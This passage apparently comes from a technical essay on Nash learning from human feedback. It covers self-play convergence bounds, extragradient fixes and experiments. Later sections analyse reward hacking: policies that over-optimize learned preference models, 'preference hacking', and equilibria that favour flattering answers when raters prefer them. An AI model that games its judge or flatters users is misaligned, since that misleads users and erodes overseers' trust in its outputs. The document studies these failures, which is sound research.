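$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y\succ\pi^*_\tau)/\tau}.$$

In the A/B/C example with equal reference probabilities and $\tau = 0.1$, the solution is about 37% A, 44% B and 20% C. A rival that always gives B beats it in 52% of comparisons without the penalty. At $\tau = 0.008$, the solution is 49% A, 35% B and 16% C, which is much closer to the Nash policy without a penalty.

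Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that includes Hedge. Each update has two steps. The first mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}.$$

The mixture is geometric, meaning that it averages log-probabilities. An answer that either policy considers very unlikely therefore remains fairly unlikely. The second step raises the probability of answers that do well against the mixture:

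$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{mix}}_t(y)\, e^{\eta_t P(y\succ\pi^{\text{mix}}_t)}.$$

Self-play in the regularized game starts from the same mixture and differs only in the opponent used to measure win rates, which is the current policy $\pi_t$.

Munos and colleagues prove that each Nash-MD update satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

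The pull towards the reference policy shrinks the divergence by a factor of $1 - \eta_t\tau$, and the size of the step adds an error of at most $2\eta_t^2$. With a fixed step size the error never goes away, so the proof uses steps that get smaller, $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$. The result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The convergence is last-iterate, so the developer can keep the final policy and discard the earlier ones. The convergence bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or on how rare they are under the reference policy.

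The bound depends heavily on $\tau$. Munos and colleagues used $\tau = 0.008$ in their language-model experiments, which makes the bound $125{,}000/(T+1)$. It falls below 1 only after about 125,000 exact updates, and even with a divergence of 1, two policies can put most of their probability on different answers. Guaranteeing that the probabilities they assign to any set of answers differ by at most ten percentage points would take about 6 million updates. The experiments ran for 10,000 training steps, which gives a bound of 12.5.

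The bound adds nothing during roughly the first 2,000 updates. The regularized Nash policy must score at least one half against the reference policy after its penalty is subtracted, and its plain win rate cannot exceed 1. Its divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most $1/(2\tau)$, or 62.5, before training begins. These are worst-case figures, and real training may converge much faster, but a developer cannot use the theorem to confirm that it has. The theorem's step sizes would also be extreme in practice. The first is $1/\tau = 125$, enough to put almost all the probability on B in a single update of the A/B/C example.

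The paper is less clear about whether ordinary self-play also converges with the penalty. Munos and colleagues do not expect last-iterate convergence from their self-play variant, but they report that Shani and colleagues proved it in 2024 for MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations that uses the same self-play update. MTPO's proven convergence rate worsens as the probability of the reference policy's rarest possible answer falls. The guarantee is therefore very weak for a language model, which can produce answers of almost zero probability.

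The A/B/C example suggests that the outcome depends on the balance between penalty and step size. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 2$, regularized self-play comes within a percentage point of its equilibrium after about 15 updates. With $\tau = 0.008$ and the same step size, the penalty is too weak, and each update near the equilibrium increases the policy's distance from it by about 0.4%. For this $\tau$, convergence requires a step size below about 1.6. At $\eta = 1$ the policy converges, but halving the distance takes about 230 updates.

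### From the theorem to a training run

These calculations assume exact updates on a list of answers, and a real run departs from the theorems in several ways. The theorems assume the developer can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately, but changing a network's weights affects many answers and many prompts at once. The average policy is also awkward to use, because sampling from it exactly means storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. Averaging the weights takes less storage, and Munos and colleagues do this in a variant called Nash-EMA, but they note that the result need not match the average of the policies. The practical version of SPO instead returns the single policy that did best on validation data, and the theorem about averages does not cover that policy.

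A further difficulty is that Nash-MD's geometric mixture is impractical to compute over complete answers. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the exact mixture would require a sum over all possible answers. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two policies' probabilities at each token, which can give a very different result. Suppose both policies begin with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and continue identically after "yes". After "no" there are two possible continuations, and one policy chooses the first 99% of the time while the other chooses it only 1% of the time. An equal mixture over complete answers begins with "yes" 83% of the time, because the policies agree on those answers. Mixing token by token leaves the share at 50%. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of this difference to future work.

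Their practical algorithm also takes one gradient step where the theorem solves a full optimization problem. It samples $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from the mixture, then changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log\pi(y|x)\left(P(y\succ y'|x)-\tfrac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right).$$

Munos and colleagues argue that this captures the essence of Nash-MD, and they describe a more faithful version that would take several gradient steps before changing the opponent. In the theorem, the reference policy's share of the mixture is $\eta_t\tau$, which falls towards zero. In the experiments, they use a separately chosen constant for this share, and they suggest letting it shrink in future work.

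Methods such as SPPO work in rounds, and a run may have only a few. In the standard analysis of Hedge with the best fixed step size, a rival's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half by at most $\sqrt{K/(2T)}$, where $K$ is the rival's KL divergence from the starting policy and $T$ is the number of updates. If $K$ is 10, guaranteeing a margin of at most one percentage point requires 50,000 updates. After three, the bound is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The model may still have improved greatly in those rounds, but the convergence theorem doesn't show that it did.

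The choice of training pairs also matters. SPPO's loss is an average over answers drawn from the current policy, but its algorithm lets developers keep only some of them. If they keep just the best and worst answers to each prompt, the network isn't trained directly on the answers in between. This would not matter under an exact update, because the formula determines every probability, but a network has to extrapolate to the answers left out.

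### Experiments with a known answer

Swamy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether self-play finds the equilibrium, using problems designed to have cyclic preferences. In the simplest, a small neural network chose among three options. The preferences came from three groups that each cared about only one pair of options, much like the three types of rater in Munos and colleagues' example. Across a range of group sizes, SPO's choices almost exactly matched the Nash policy calculated for those sizes, while a policy trained on a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option.

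The test was fairly generous to the reward model, because the researchers kept retraining it on new comparisons. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model updated often enough might find the equilibrium on average, because its scores would track win rates against the current policy. They tried more frequent updates, but training became unstable.

The match applies only to the average policy, because the researchers reported how often the network chose each option over all 50 million steps of each run. Under the theorem, this average should approach equilibrium, but a policy that circled for the entire run, as in the A/B/C table, could produce the same result. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem for a small network but doesn't show whether the final policy was near the Nash policy.

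In their second test, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") moved around on a flat surface, and the preference function compared its final positions. The function favoured positions further from the centre, up to a distance of 10, and made each position lose to those in a 45-degree slice just ahead of it around the circle, so every direction could be beaten by another. The researchers could not calculate the exact equilibrium, but by symmetry it should spread the ant evenly over all directions at a sufficient distance from the centre. During training, the ant's final position instead swept round in full circles of radius 10 on average, and the pattern held across ten runs.

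Swamy and colleagues reasonably treat this as the expected behaviour on average. If the ant mostly headed in one direction at a time, as the sweeping suggests, then each individual policy was easy to beat by aiming slightly further round. Only the policies from the whole training run, taken together, resembled the Nash policy. A developer who releases the last checkpoint of a language model would similarly get a single policy from training rather than the average over it.

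SPO also matched or beat the reward model on standard control tasks in which a true reward determined the preferences and every label was correct. When the researchers flipped each preference with a fixed probability, SPO kept up with reward modelling in some environments but did "noticeably worse" in others. Random flips below 50% do not change which behaviour wins most often, so the equilibrium was still the right target. SPO probably had trouble estimating it because it passed the noisy comparisons straight to the policy, whereas a reward model averages over many labels as it learns.

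This weakness may be smaller for language models, because NLHF normally fits a preference model first, and that model also averages over labels. Swamy and colleagues leave this question to future work. Their result still counts against removing the learned model and training directly on individual human judgements, which are noisy.

### Methods that stop the circling

One remedy is to look ahead before each update. An extragradient method first takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the original policy and uses those win rates for the real update. In a cycle, this lets the policy respond to the opponent's anticipated next position. Near the equilibrium of the A/B/C example, with $\eta = 2$, an ordinary self-play update increases the distance to it by about 2%, while an extragradient update reduces it by about 2%. Each extragradient update needs a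 second set of samples and comparisons.

Munos and colleagues trace the idea to work by Korpelevich in 1976. Swamy and colleagues note that a related "optimistic" rule, which predicts the next win rates from recent ones, would give SPO last-iterate convergence. Two methods from 2025 apply Korpelevich's idea to NLHF. Nash Mirror Prox converges to the regularized Nash policy at a linear rate, so its distance from that policy shrinks by a constant factor with each update. This is far faster than Nash-MD's $1/T$ rate in the long run. Extragradient Preference Optimization has a similar guarantee for the regularized game and a guarantee of slower convergence for the game without a penalty.

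COMAL addresses a different limitation, the gap between the regularized Nash policy and the true one. Reducing the regularization penalty narrows that gap but makes training slower and less stable. COMAL instead keeps the penalty, solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. It includes a theorem that the policies converge to the Nash policy of the original, unregularized game.

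In the A/B/C example with $\tau = 0.1$, the first solution is 37% A, 44% B and 20% C. Using that solution as the reference gives a second solution of about 44% A, 43% B and 13% C. The KL divergence from the Nash policy falls from 0.087 at the start to 0.038 and then 0.021, whereas it rose under plain self-play. But the original reference policy constrains the result less as the rounds go on, which weakens the safeguard the penalty was meant to provide.

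None of these changes helps with answers that the policy never produces. All the updates multiply existing probabilities, and the judge evaluates only the answers that the policy samples. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts and training draws five samples per prompt in each round, the answer would take about 200,000 rounds to appear. The exact update would raise its probability from the start, but the sampled version has no basis for doing so until the answer appears. Nan and colleagues address this exploration problem in their 2026 work on iterative Nash preference optimization. Solving it requires different samples, whereas a policy that circles needs a better update rule, so a method can solve either problem without solving the other.

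### Measuring the distance in a large model

No published work appears to measure how far a large language model's policy is from equilibrium. Calculating the KL divergence in the theorems requires knowing the equilibrium, which nobody can compute over all possible answers. Researchers usually compare trained models with one another instead. In the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, one Nash-MD model beat or tied all 13 other policies, according to the preference model used in training. However, none of those policies had been trained to beat it, and the Nash guarantee covers every possible policy, including ones trained to do so.

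A stronger test would be to freeze the trained policy and train a new one to defeat it. If the new policy won 60% of comparisons, the original would be at least ten percentage points short of the 50% win rate that a Nash policy guarantees. If the new policy failed to win more than half, that would be weaker evidence, because its training might have been inadequate. The test takes about as much compute as another training run.

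The equilibrium condition for the regularized game offers a cheaper check. At equilibrium, the quantity

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{P(y\succ\pi|x)}{\tau}$$

is the same for every answer to a prompt. A developer could sample a few dozen answers, estimate their win rates with the preference model, and see how much this quantity varies. With $\tau = 0.008$ the condition is demanding. If one answer wins 60% of comparisons against the policy and another wins 50%, training must have multiplied the odds of the first over the second by about 270,000. A large spread would show that the policy has not reached equilibrium, although a small one would say nothing about answers missing from the sample.

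Whether the final policy needs checking depends on the preferences. If one answer beats all the others, plain self-play moves towards it, and the final policy should be sound after enough updates. Plain self-play circles only when no such answer exists. Its theory is therefore weakest in the cases that first motivated the game, and the methods that fix this in theory still need to be tested on a language model with known cycles in its preferences.

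## Reward hacking when the reward is a learned preference model

When self-play works, it finds the equilibrium of whatever preference model the developer supplies. That model is a neural network fitted to a limited number of comparisons, so its predictions sometimes differ from people's actual preferences, and training may push the policy towards answers where the two differ. Munos and colleagues hoped that optimizing preferences directly would avoid this problem, which is well known from RLHF.

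Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect substitute that training maximizes. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

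Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes the policy worse.

A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers are truly worth 10, 8 and 0 points, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always gives the second answer has a true average of 8 and a proxy average of 4. A policy that splits evenly between the first and third answers averages 5 on both. Training on the proxy would favour the mixed policy, although its true average is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomize freely, as language models do, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. The definition is strict because a pair counts as hackable if any change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, whether or not training would make that change.

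This result also applies to preference models. During a single update, the opponent is fixed, and each answer's win rate against that opponent acts as its reward. The win rate predicted by the preference model is a proxy for the true reward, which is the win rate among real people. Pairwise training would therefore be safer only if a preference model made smaller errors than a reward model, or errors that were harder to exploit.

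A more accurate preference model would not prevent some forms of reward hacking. An agent may tamper with the sensors or memory that produce its reward, or exploit a flaw in a program that scores its task. A policy may also flatter raters who reward flattery, and a perfectly accurate model of their preferences would still encourage this. The argument for preference models applies only to differences between the learned model's preferences and those of the people whose comparisons it was fitted to.

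### Errors that more data cannot remove

When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted reward depends on which policy produced the comparisons. In the earlier example with the formal answer A, the informal answer B and B's flawed copy C, the reward model overrates B against A. If a developer collects new data in which A is more common, B's average win rate falls by more than the old scores predict, so the scores have to change. Munos and colleagues use the same step in their general proof. Where the formula holds exactly, the reward is the same for every mix of answers, and preference models have no advantage on this point.

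RLHF changes the mix of answers during training. The policy in the example soon stops giving C, but B keeps the high score it got from its wins over C. As the policy moves towards B, its reward rises even though most people would rather have A. This reward hacking occurs without any noise in the data, and a larger dataset with the same mix of answers would not prevent it.

A preference model with unlimited data avoids this mistake. Developers train it to predict the winner of each comparison, and the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first answer. That share does not depend on how often the pair appears in the data, as long as it appears at all. Munos and colleagues add that a preference model is also more practical for training in several rounds, because developers could keep it and add new comparisons, whereas they would have to relearn a reward model when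 the answers change.

They also acknowledge that with finite data or an imperfect network, a preference model is less accurate on pairs with few comparisons, so it too depends on which answers the developers collected.

### Errors from too few comparisons

Limited data may even favour the reward model. For 100 answers to one prompt, a reward model has to learn 99 differences in score, whereas an unrestricted preference model has to learn 4,950 probabilities. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly, each answer appears about 200 times but each pair only about twice. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a neural network shares information between similar answers. Still, a reward model can use an answer's results against some answers to predict how it will do against others. This pooling reduces the effect of noise, but it also misleads the reward model in the example with the flawed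 copy.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, studied what happens when some answers appear in very few comparisons. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a poor answer wins one of its few comparisons by luck, and training makes it much more likely. In Type II, a good answer loses by bad luck, and training suppresses it even if the original model already favoured it. Such luck is common, since under the Bradley-Terry model an answer that scores one point below another is still chosen 27% of the time.

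Several methods are provably vulnerable to both types of reward hacking. The proof for Type I uses constructed cases with three answers, where the best answer appears in most of the data. In these cases, DPO, IPO and two other methods still fall more than 0.15 short of the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. For Type II, the starting model is already the best available policy, and training makes it more than 0.1 worse with at least the same probability. Keeping the trained model close to the starting model doesn't prevent either failure.

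IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula, so its failure shows that a method can drop that assumption and still be misled by a comparison that came out wrong by chance. The proofs cover methods that train on a fixed dataset, not Nash methods, but a preference model fitted to the same lone comparison would have the same misleading evidence. Rashidinejad and Tian respond by giving more weight to answers that the data cover well and by adjusting the labels of untrustworthy comparisons so that they affect training less. Developers could try either idea with a pairwise model.

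### Whether a moving opponent helps

Self-play may be another safeguard, because the opponent changes with the policy. Suppose people do not care whether an answer ends with a confident summary, but the judge gives answers with a summary an 80% chance of beating the same answers without one. If the opponent is a fixed reference policy that never writes summaries, adding them raises the policy's win rate by 30 percentage points. In self-play, this gain disappears once every answer has a summary, but the summaries remain because a policy that dropped them would lose 80% of its comparisons.

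If the preference model wrongly prefers one answer to all others, that answer is a Condorcet winner in the learned game, and without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives it. Training against a changing opponent protects only against errors that depend on the opponent's answer. For example, if the model wrongly favored very short answers over the reference policy's rambling ones, very short answers would benefit from that error only while the opponent kept rambling.

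Unlike a reward, a win rate also has an upper limit. In RLHF, a high enough score can make an answer more likely by any factor. In the regularized game, win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the judge can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.1$ this is about 22,000, which would keep a sufficiently rare answer rare. At the $\tau = 0.008$ that Munos and colleagues used, it is about $10^{54}$, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

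### The DeepMind summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compared the two approaches on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model on 92,820 human comparisons, using T5X language models with 3 billion parameters each. On test comparisons with high-confidence labels, the preference model's best accuracy was about 78% and the reward model's about 76%. A preference model with 11 billion parameters did only slightly better than the one with 3 billion.

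The small gap between the two models may not come from dropping the Bradley-Terry formula, because their prompts also differed. The preference model saw both summaries at once, and it started as a language model instructed to act as an expert rater and pick the better one. The reward model saw only the post and one summary. The test comparisons came from existing data, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on unusual summaries that a policy might produce during training.

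The researchers then trained a smaller model for 10,000 steps with each method, starting from a version that had learned to imitate good summaries. This version was also the reference policy. To evaluate the results, they used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, instead of people. It compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

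In Nash-MD, the policy trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The table shows results for different blends. A reference share of 0% is pure self-play, and at 100% the policy trains only against the reference.

| Reference share of opponent | Wins against RLHF, training judge | Wins against RLHF, PaLM 2 | Wins against reference, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1% | 48.9% | 98.3% |
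| 12.5% | 76.9% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 25% | 75.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 37.5% | 74.4% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 66.1% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 62.5% | 45.0% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 75% | 34.0% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, the best Nash-MD run beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, while pure self-play did no better than RLHF. The results do not change smoothly with the blend. The runs at 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% scored 59.8%, 51.9% and 56.1%, so chance differences between training runs may be larger than the stated margin of error. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is superior. The two approaches relied on different learned models, and a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of those models.

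The penalties for leaving the reference policy also differed. The researchers tried several values and chose 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the Nash methods. These values are closer than they look, because RLHF weighs the penalty against a score and the Nash methods weigh it against a probability. For two closely matched answers, an extra point of score raises the chance of winning by roughly 25 percentage points, so 0.05 on the score scale corresponds to about 0.0125 on the probability scale. This conversion doesn't hold for lopsided comparisons, since a score can keep rising after the win rate has almost reached 100%.

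The experiment gives little support to the idea that a pairwise judge is hard to exploit. Self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time when judged by the preference model used in training, but 48.9% of the time when judged by PaLM 2. The four policies with the highest win rates against RLHF under the training judge saw those rates fall by 17 to 25 percentage points under PaLM 2, while the rates of the three lowest fell by 1 to 6.

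The KL penalty does not explain this disagreement, even though the paper describes the training judge's figures as including it. With the penalty included, RLHF scores 97.5% against the reference policy. Since no win rate can exceed 100%, the penalty can lower RLHF's score by at most 2.5 points, and self-play's plain win rate over RLHF must still be about 72% or more. The disagreement may reflect harmless preferences that the judge shares with the policies it trained, rather than exploitation. RLHF might have the same advantage under its own reward model, but the paper does not report those scores.

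### A case of "preference hacking"?

Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained only against the reference policy may have engaged in "preference hacking", learning to satisfy the preference model against one particular opponent and little else. It beat the reference 94.3% of the time but won only 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. The paper's discussion gives 94.3% as the score against self-play, but its table lists 21.1% for that match-up.

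This policy seems to have optimized its own objective poorly, which is a simpler explanation than hacking. Hacking should produce a high score from the training judge and a low one from an outside judge. But the training judge gave this policy 93.3% against the reference, and PaLM 2, the outside judge, gave it 94.3%. The training judge also scored every other trained model above 93.3%, although this policy was the only one trained directly to beat the reference.

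Its heavy defeat by RLHF is also unsurprising if quality follows a single Bradley-Terry scale. It beat the reference 94.3% of the time and RLHF beat the reference 99.0% of the time, so on such a scale it should beat RLHF about 14% of the time. The observed rate was 14.8%. The close match is partly luck, because win rates near 100% are hard to measure precisely. A single scale does not fit the best Nash-MD run, which did slightly worse than RLHF against the reference but won their direct comparison.

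A weak fixed opponent probably makes training less effective because a policy that already wins 94% of its comparisons has little left to gain. On a Bradley-Terry scale, raising the policy's lead over that opponent from three points to five would increase its win rate only from 95% to 99%, even though the improved policy would beat the earlier one 88% of the time. If the opponent improves along with the policy, such gains still show up clearly in the win rate. This is a good reason to use self-play, but it relates to the strength of the training signal, not to reward hacking.

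A direct test of hacking would track the policies throughout training. Researchers could have a trusted judge label one set of comparisons, fit a reward model and a preference model of equal size to those labels, and train a policy on each. They would then plot the trusted judge's verdict against each policy's distance from the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. If preference models are harder to exploit, the fall should come later or be smaller for the policy trained on the preference model. The DeepMind results cover only finished models, so they can't show whether this happens.

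### Why a game may need wider data

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) worked out how much damage an inaccurate preference model can do in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. Their method, Best-of-Nash, leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, it draws $N$ answers, compares every pair using the preference model, calculates the Nash mixture of the $N$ answers, and samples one answer from that mixture. This is a pairwise version of best-of-$N$ sampling, which returns the answer with the highest reward. Drawing more answers in best-of-$N$ always raises the expected reward of the returned answer, but beyond some point it can lower the answer's actual quality.

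Their bound uses two quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the reference policy. The second measures coverage:

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The maximum comes from a policy that always gives the reference policy's rarest answer, so $C_{\text{uni}}$ is 1 divided by that answer's probability. With enough samples, the difference between the best rival's win rate and the policy's own worst win rate is at most $3\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$. For ten equally common answers and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 0.3, so no rival wins more than 65% of the time. This takes 212 samples. Hosseini and colleagues also show that in the worst case no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

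The bound guarantees nothing for a language model, which can produce answers of almost zero probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a terrible answer once in 10,000 samples. People reject it every time, but the preference model gives it a 100% chance of beating any other answer. Because the answer is so rare, the error $\varepsilon$ is only about 1.4 percentage points. The terrible answer appears about 0.1% of the time when Best-of-Nash draws ten samples and 63% of the time when it draws 10,000. Best-of-Nash returns it whenever it appears, so drawing more samples makes the result worse, as it can with a reward model.

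Hosseini and colleagues report that Best-of-Nash and a faster variant substantially outperformed the unmodified model on three datasets. On Reddit summaries, both methods matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. The pairwise method is therefore useful, but replacing a reward with a Nash mixture does not by itself remove the risk of searching too widely with an imperfect judge.

The Nash guarantee also requires broader data than a typical guarantee for reward-based training. Suppose the data contain many comparisons in which A beats B 70% of the time, and none that involve a rare answer C. A cautious developer can choose A and be confident of doing as well as with any answer the data cover. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a guarantee of this type for their own reward-based method, which competes with the best policy that the data cover well. The Nash guarantee also requires A to win at least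 half the time against C. If C beats A 90% of the time, the guarantee fails, and the developer cannot tell this from the data. To confirm that A is a Nash policy, the developer would need evidence of how A compares with every other possible answer.

This extra requirement comes from the stricter goal, not from using pairs. A developer could relax it by considering only rivals close to the reference policy, whose answers the data are more likely to cover. The KL penalty has roughly this effect, since it penalizes rivals for their distance from that policy.

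### Later rounds of self-play with a small judge

The problem of straying too far from the original model is worst for methods that don't penalize it. SPPO, the regression method of Wu and colleagues, penalizes each policy for moving away from the previous one but not from the original model. It relies on PairRM, a small preference model that stays the same throughout training, so the new answers generated each round don't correct its errors.

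In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran SPPO for up to nine rounds on Mistral-7B. They measured progress by the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate peaked in the third round and then declined. They next added different penalties for moving away from the original model.

| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
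|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Chi-squared | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| Reverse KL | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% |

RLHF uses reverse KL as its penalty. Forward KL swaps the two policies in the formula, which penalizes the new policy for giving low probability to answers that the original model gives. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy gives high probability to answers that the original model rarely produces. In this experiment, it helped much less than reverse KL, although the coverage theory would seem to support using it because it equals a policy's coverage ratio minus 1.

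Tang and colleagues hypothesize that SPPO declines because it over-optimizes PairRM. Confirming this would require showing that win rates judged by PairRM kept rising while those judged by GPT-4 fell. Overfitting to repeated prompts is another possible cause. The researchers divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts and used one per round, so any run longer than three rounds has to reuse prompts. The reverse KL penalty also does more than prevent the later decline, since the version with it was already well ahead in the second round, when SPPO was still improving.

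One result fits the over-optimization hypothesis better. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, regularized training with PairRM performed about as well as unregularized SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter judge. A penalty that mainly limits the damage from a weak judge should be able to substitute for a stronger judge. The penalties also made the answers more varied, so the policy was not converging as quickly on the answers PairRM ranked highest.

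### Confident verdicts on nearly identical answers

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified a weakness in how PairRM compares answers that mean nearly the same thing. An accurate judge should usually give each answer close to a 50% chance of being preferred, but PairRM often strongly favors one, even when a separate model rates their similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

SPPO then uses this confidence to set a precise training target. If two near-copies have estimated win rates of 95% and 5%, a step size of $\eta = 2$ sets targets that make the first about 2.5 times as likely as before and the second about 0.4 times as likely. Since the answers share most of their words, the network can separate them only by changing the probabilities of the few words that differ, which amplifies an arbitrary difference if the judge's preference was arbitrary.

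Their remedy, S-SPPO, pulls the judge's verdict towards 50% as similarity $S$ increases:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big).$$

With a similarity of 0.95, a 95% win rate becomes about 52%. A second part of the method pushes apart the network's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers, so the model can still distinguish them.

The correction assumes that similar answers are about equally good, which is not always true. Two answers about a medicine may differ only in the dose. In the example with the flawed copy, 95% of people prefer B to C. If the similarity of B and C is 0.9, S-SPPO reduces 95% to 54.5%. The model therefore learns much less from small but serious mistakes. If developers apply the formula to every pair, the winner of each pair stays the same as long as the similarity is below 1, so any Condorcet winner remains one. But in a cycle,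 the correction can change how often the Nash policy gives each answer.

The evidence that overconfidence harms training is modest. On Llama-3, SPPO's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 31.7% to 38.8% over three rounds, while its score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell by only 1.2 points, from 31.0 to 29.8, which Chen and colleagues call a "severe performance collapse". On Mistral-7B, SPPO's Arena-Hard score rose in every round, from 18.7 to 23.3, even though PairRM was the judge there too. S-SPPO's final Arena-Hard scores were slightly higher, at 31.5 on Llama-3 and 23.9 on Mistral-7B. In a test on Llama-3 with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, the adjustment for similarity alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, and adding the second part raised it to 47.5%. These results suggest that the correction is useful, but they do not establish that overconfident verdicts caused the decline.

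### When the average hides the failures

Training only on the average win rate can conceal failures even when the preference model is accurate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) addresses this with risk-sensitive preference games. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of beating each of the opponent's answers, while another always beats 60% of them and always loses to the other 40%. Both have an average win rate of 60%, so ordinary NLHF treats them as equal. A risk-sensitive objective might instead average only the worst fifth of the match-ups, which gives 60% for the first answer and zero for the second. Developers can apply the same idea to the prompts or annotator groups that the policy serves worst.

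A single policy can train against itself because one player's gain is the other's loss, but nonlinear objectives of this sort generally break that rule. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play still works for a broad class of risk measures, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measured risk, so both players still face the same problem. Their guarantee of fast convergence requires a KL penalty large enough to offset the chosen degree of risk sensitivity.

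They report that risk-sensitive training caused no statistically significant loss in win rate and improved safety, including on categories of harm held out for testing. The method can therefore expose a failure that affects only certain prompts or groups. But it assumes the preference model's probabilities are correct. If the model confidently overrates an answer against every opponent, even the worst fifth of that answer's match-ups will score highly, and training will still favour it.

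## Failures that lie in the feedback itself

Even if a preference model predicts human preferences without error and training reaches the equilibrium, the policy can still be bad, because people sometimes prefer the worse answer. This differs from sincere disagreement about taste, where neither side has to be mistaken.

### When most raters prefer flattery

A user asks whether the figures in a business plan add up, and they don't. One answer points out the error, and the other praises the plan and calls the figures sound. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, it is the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the Nash policy always gives it.

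The penalty barely changes this. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy flatters. Against this policy, the flattering answer wins $0.5p + 0.6(1-p)$ of comparisons and the correct answer wins $0.4p + 0.5(1-p)$. The difference is 0.1 for every value of $p$. The equilibrium formula for the regularized game therefore gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{flattering})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}\; e^{0.1/\tau}.$$

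If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\tau = 0.008$, the odds in favour of flattery are $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000 to 1.

In RLHF, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a 60% win rate into a score lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds are $e^{0.405/0.05} = 1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1.

Munos and colleagues chose these weights for their summarization experiment. The weights are on different scales, so the gap between the two results does not make RLHF the more truthful method. RLHF's 0.05 is comparable to about 0.0125 in the regularized game, and at $\tau = 0.0125$ the Nash odds are $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1. With comparable penalties, the two methods give the correct answer about equally rarely, and neither corrects the raters' errors.

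A better starting model offers little protection. If the reference policy gives the correct answer 99% of the time, the regularized Nash policy at $\tau = 0.008$ still favours flattery by about 2,700 to 1. A much stronger penalty would preserve the correct answer, but it would also preserve flattery in a starting model that flatters, even if 60% of raters preferred the truth. The formula depends on the size of the majority, not on whether the majority is right. The distortion theorem doesn't help either, because it relies on the assumption that people's choices are evidence of what benefits them.

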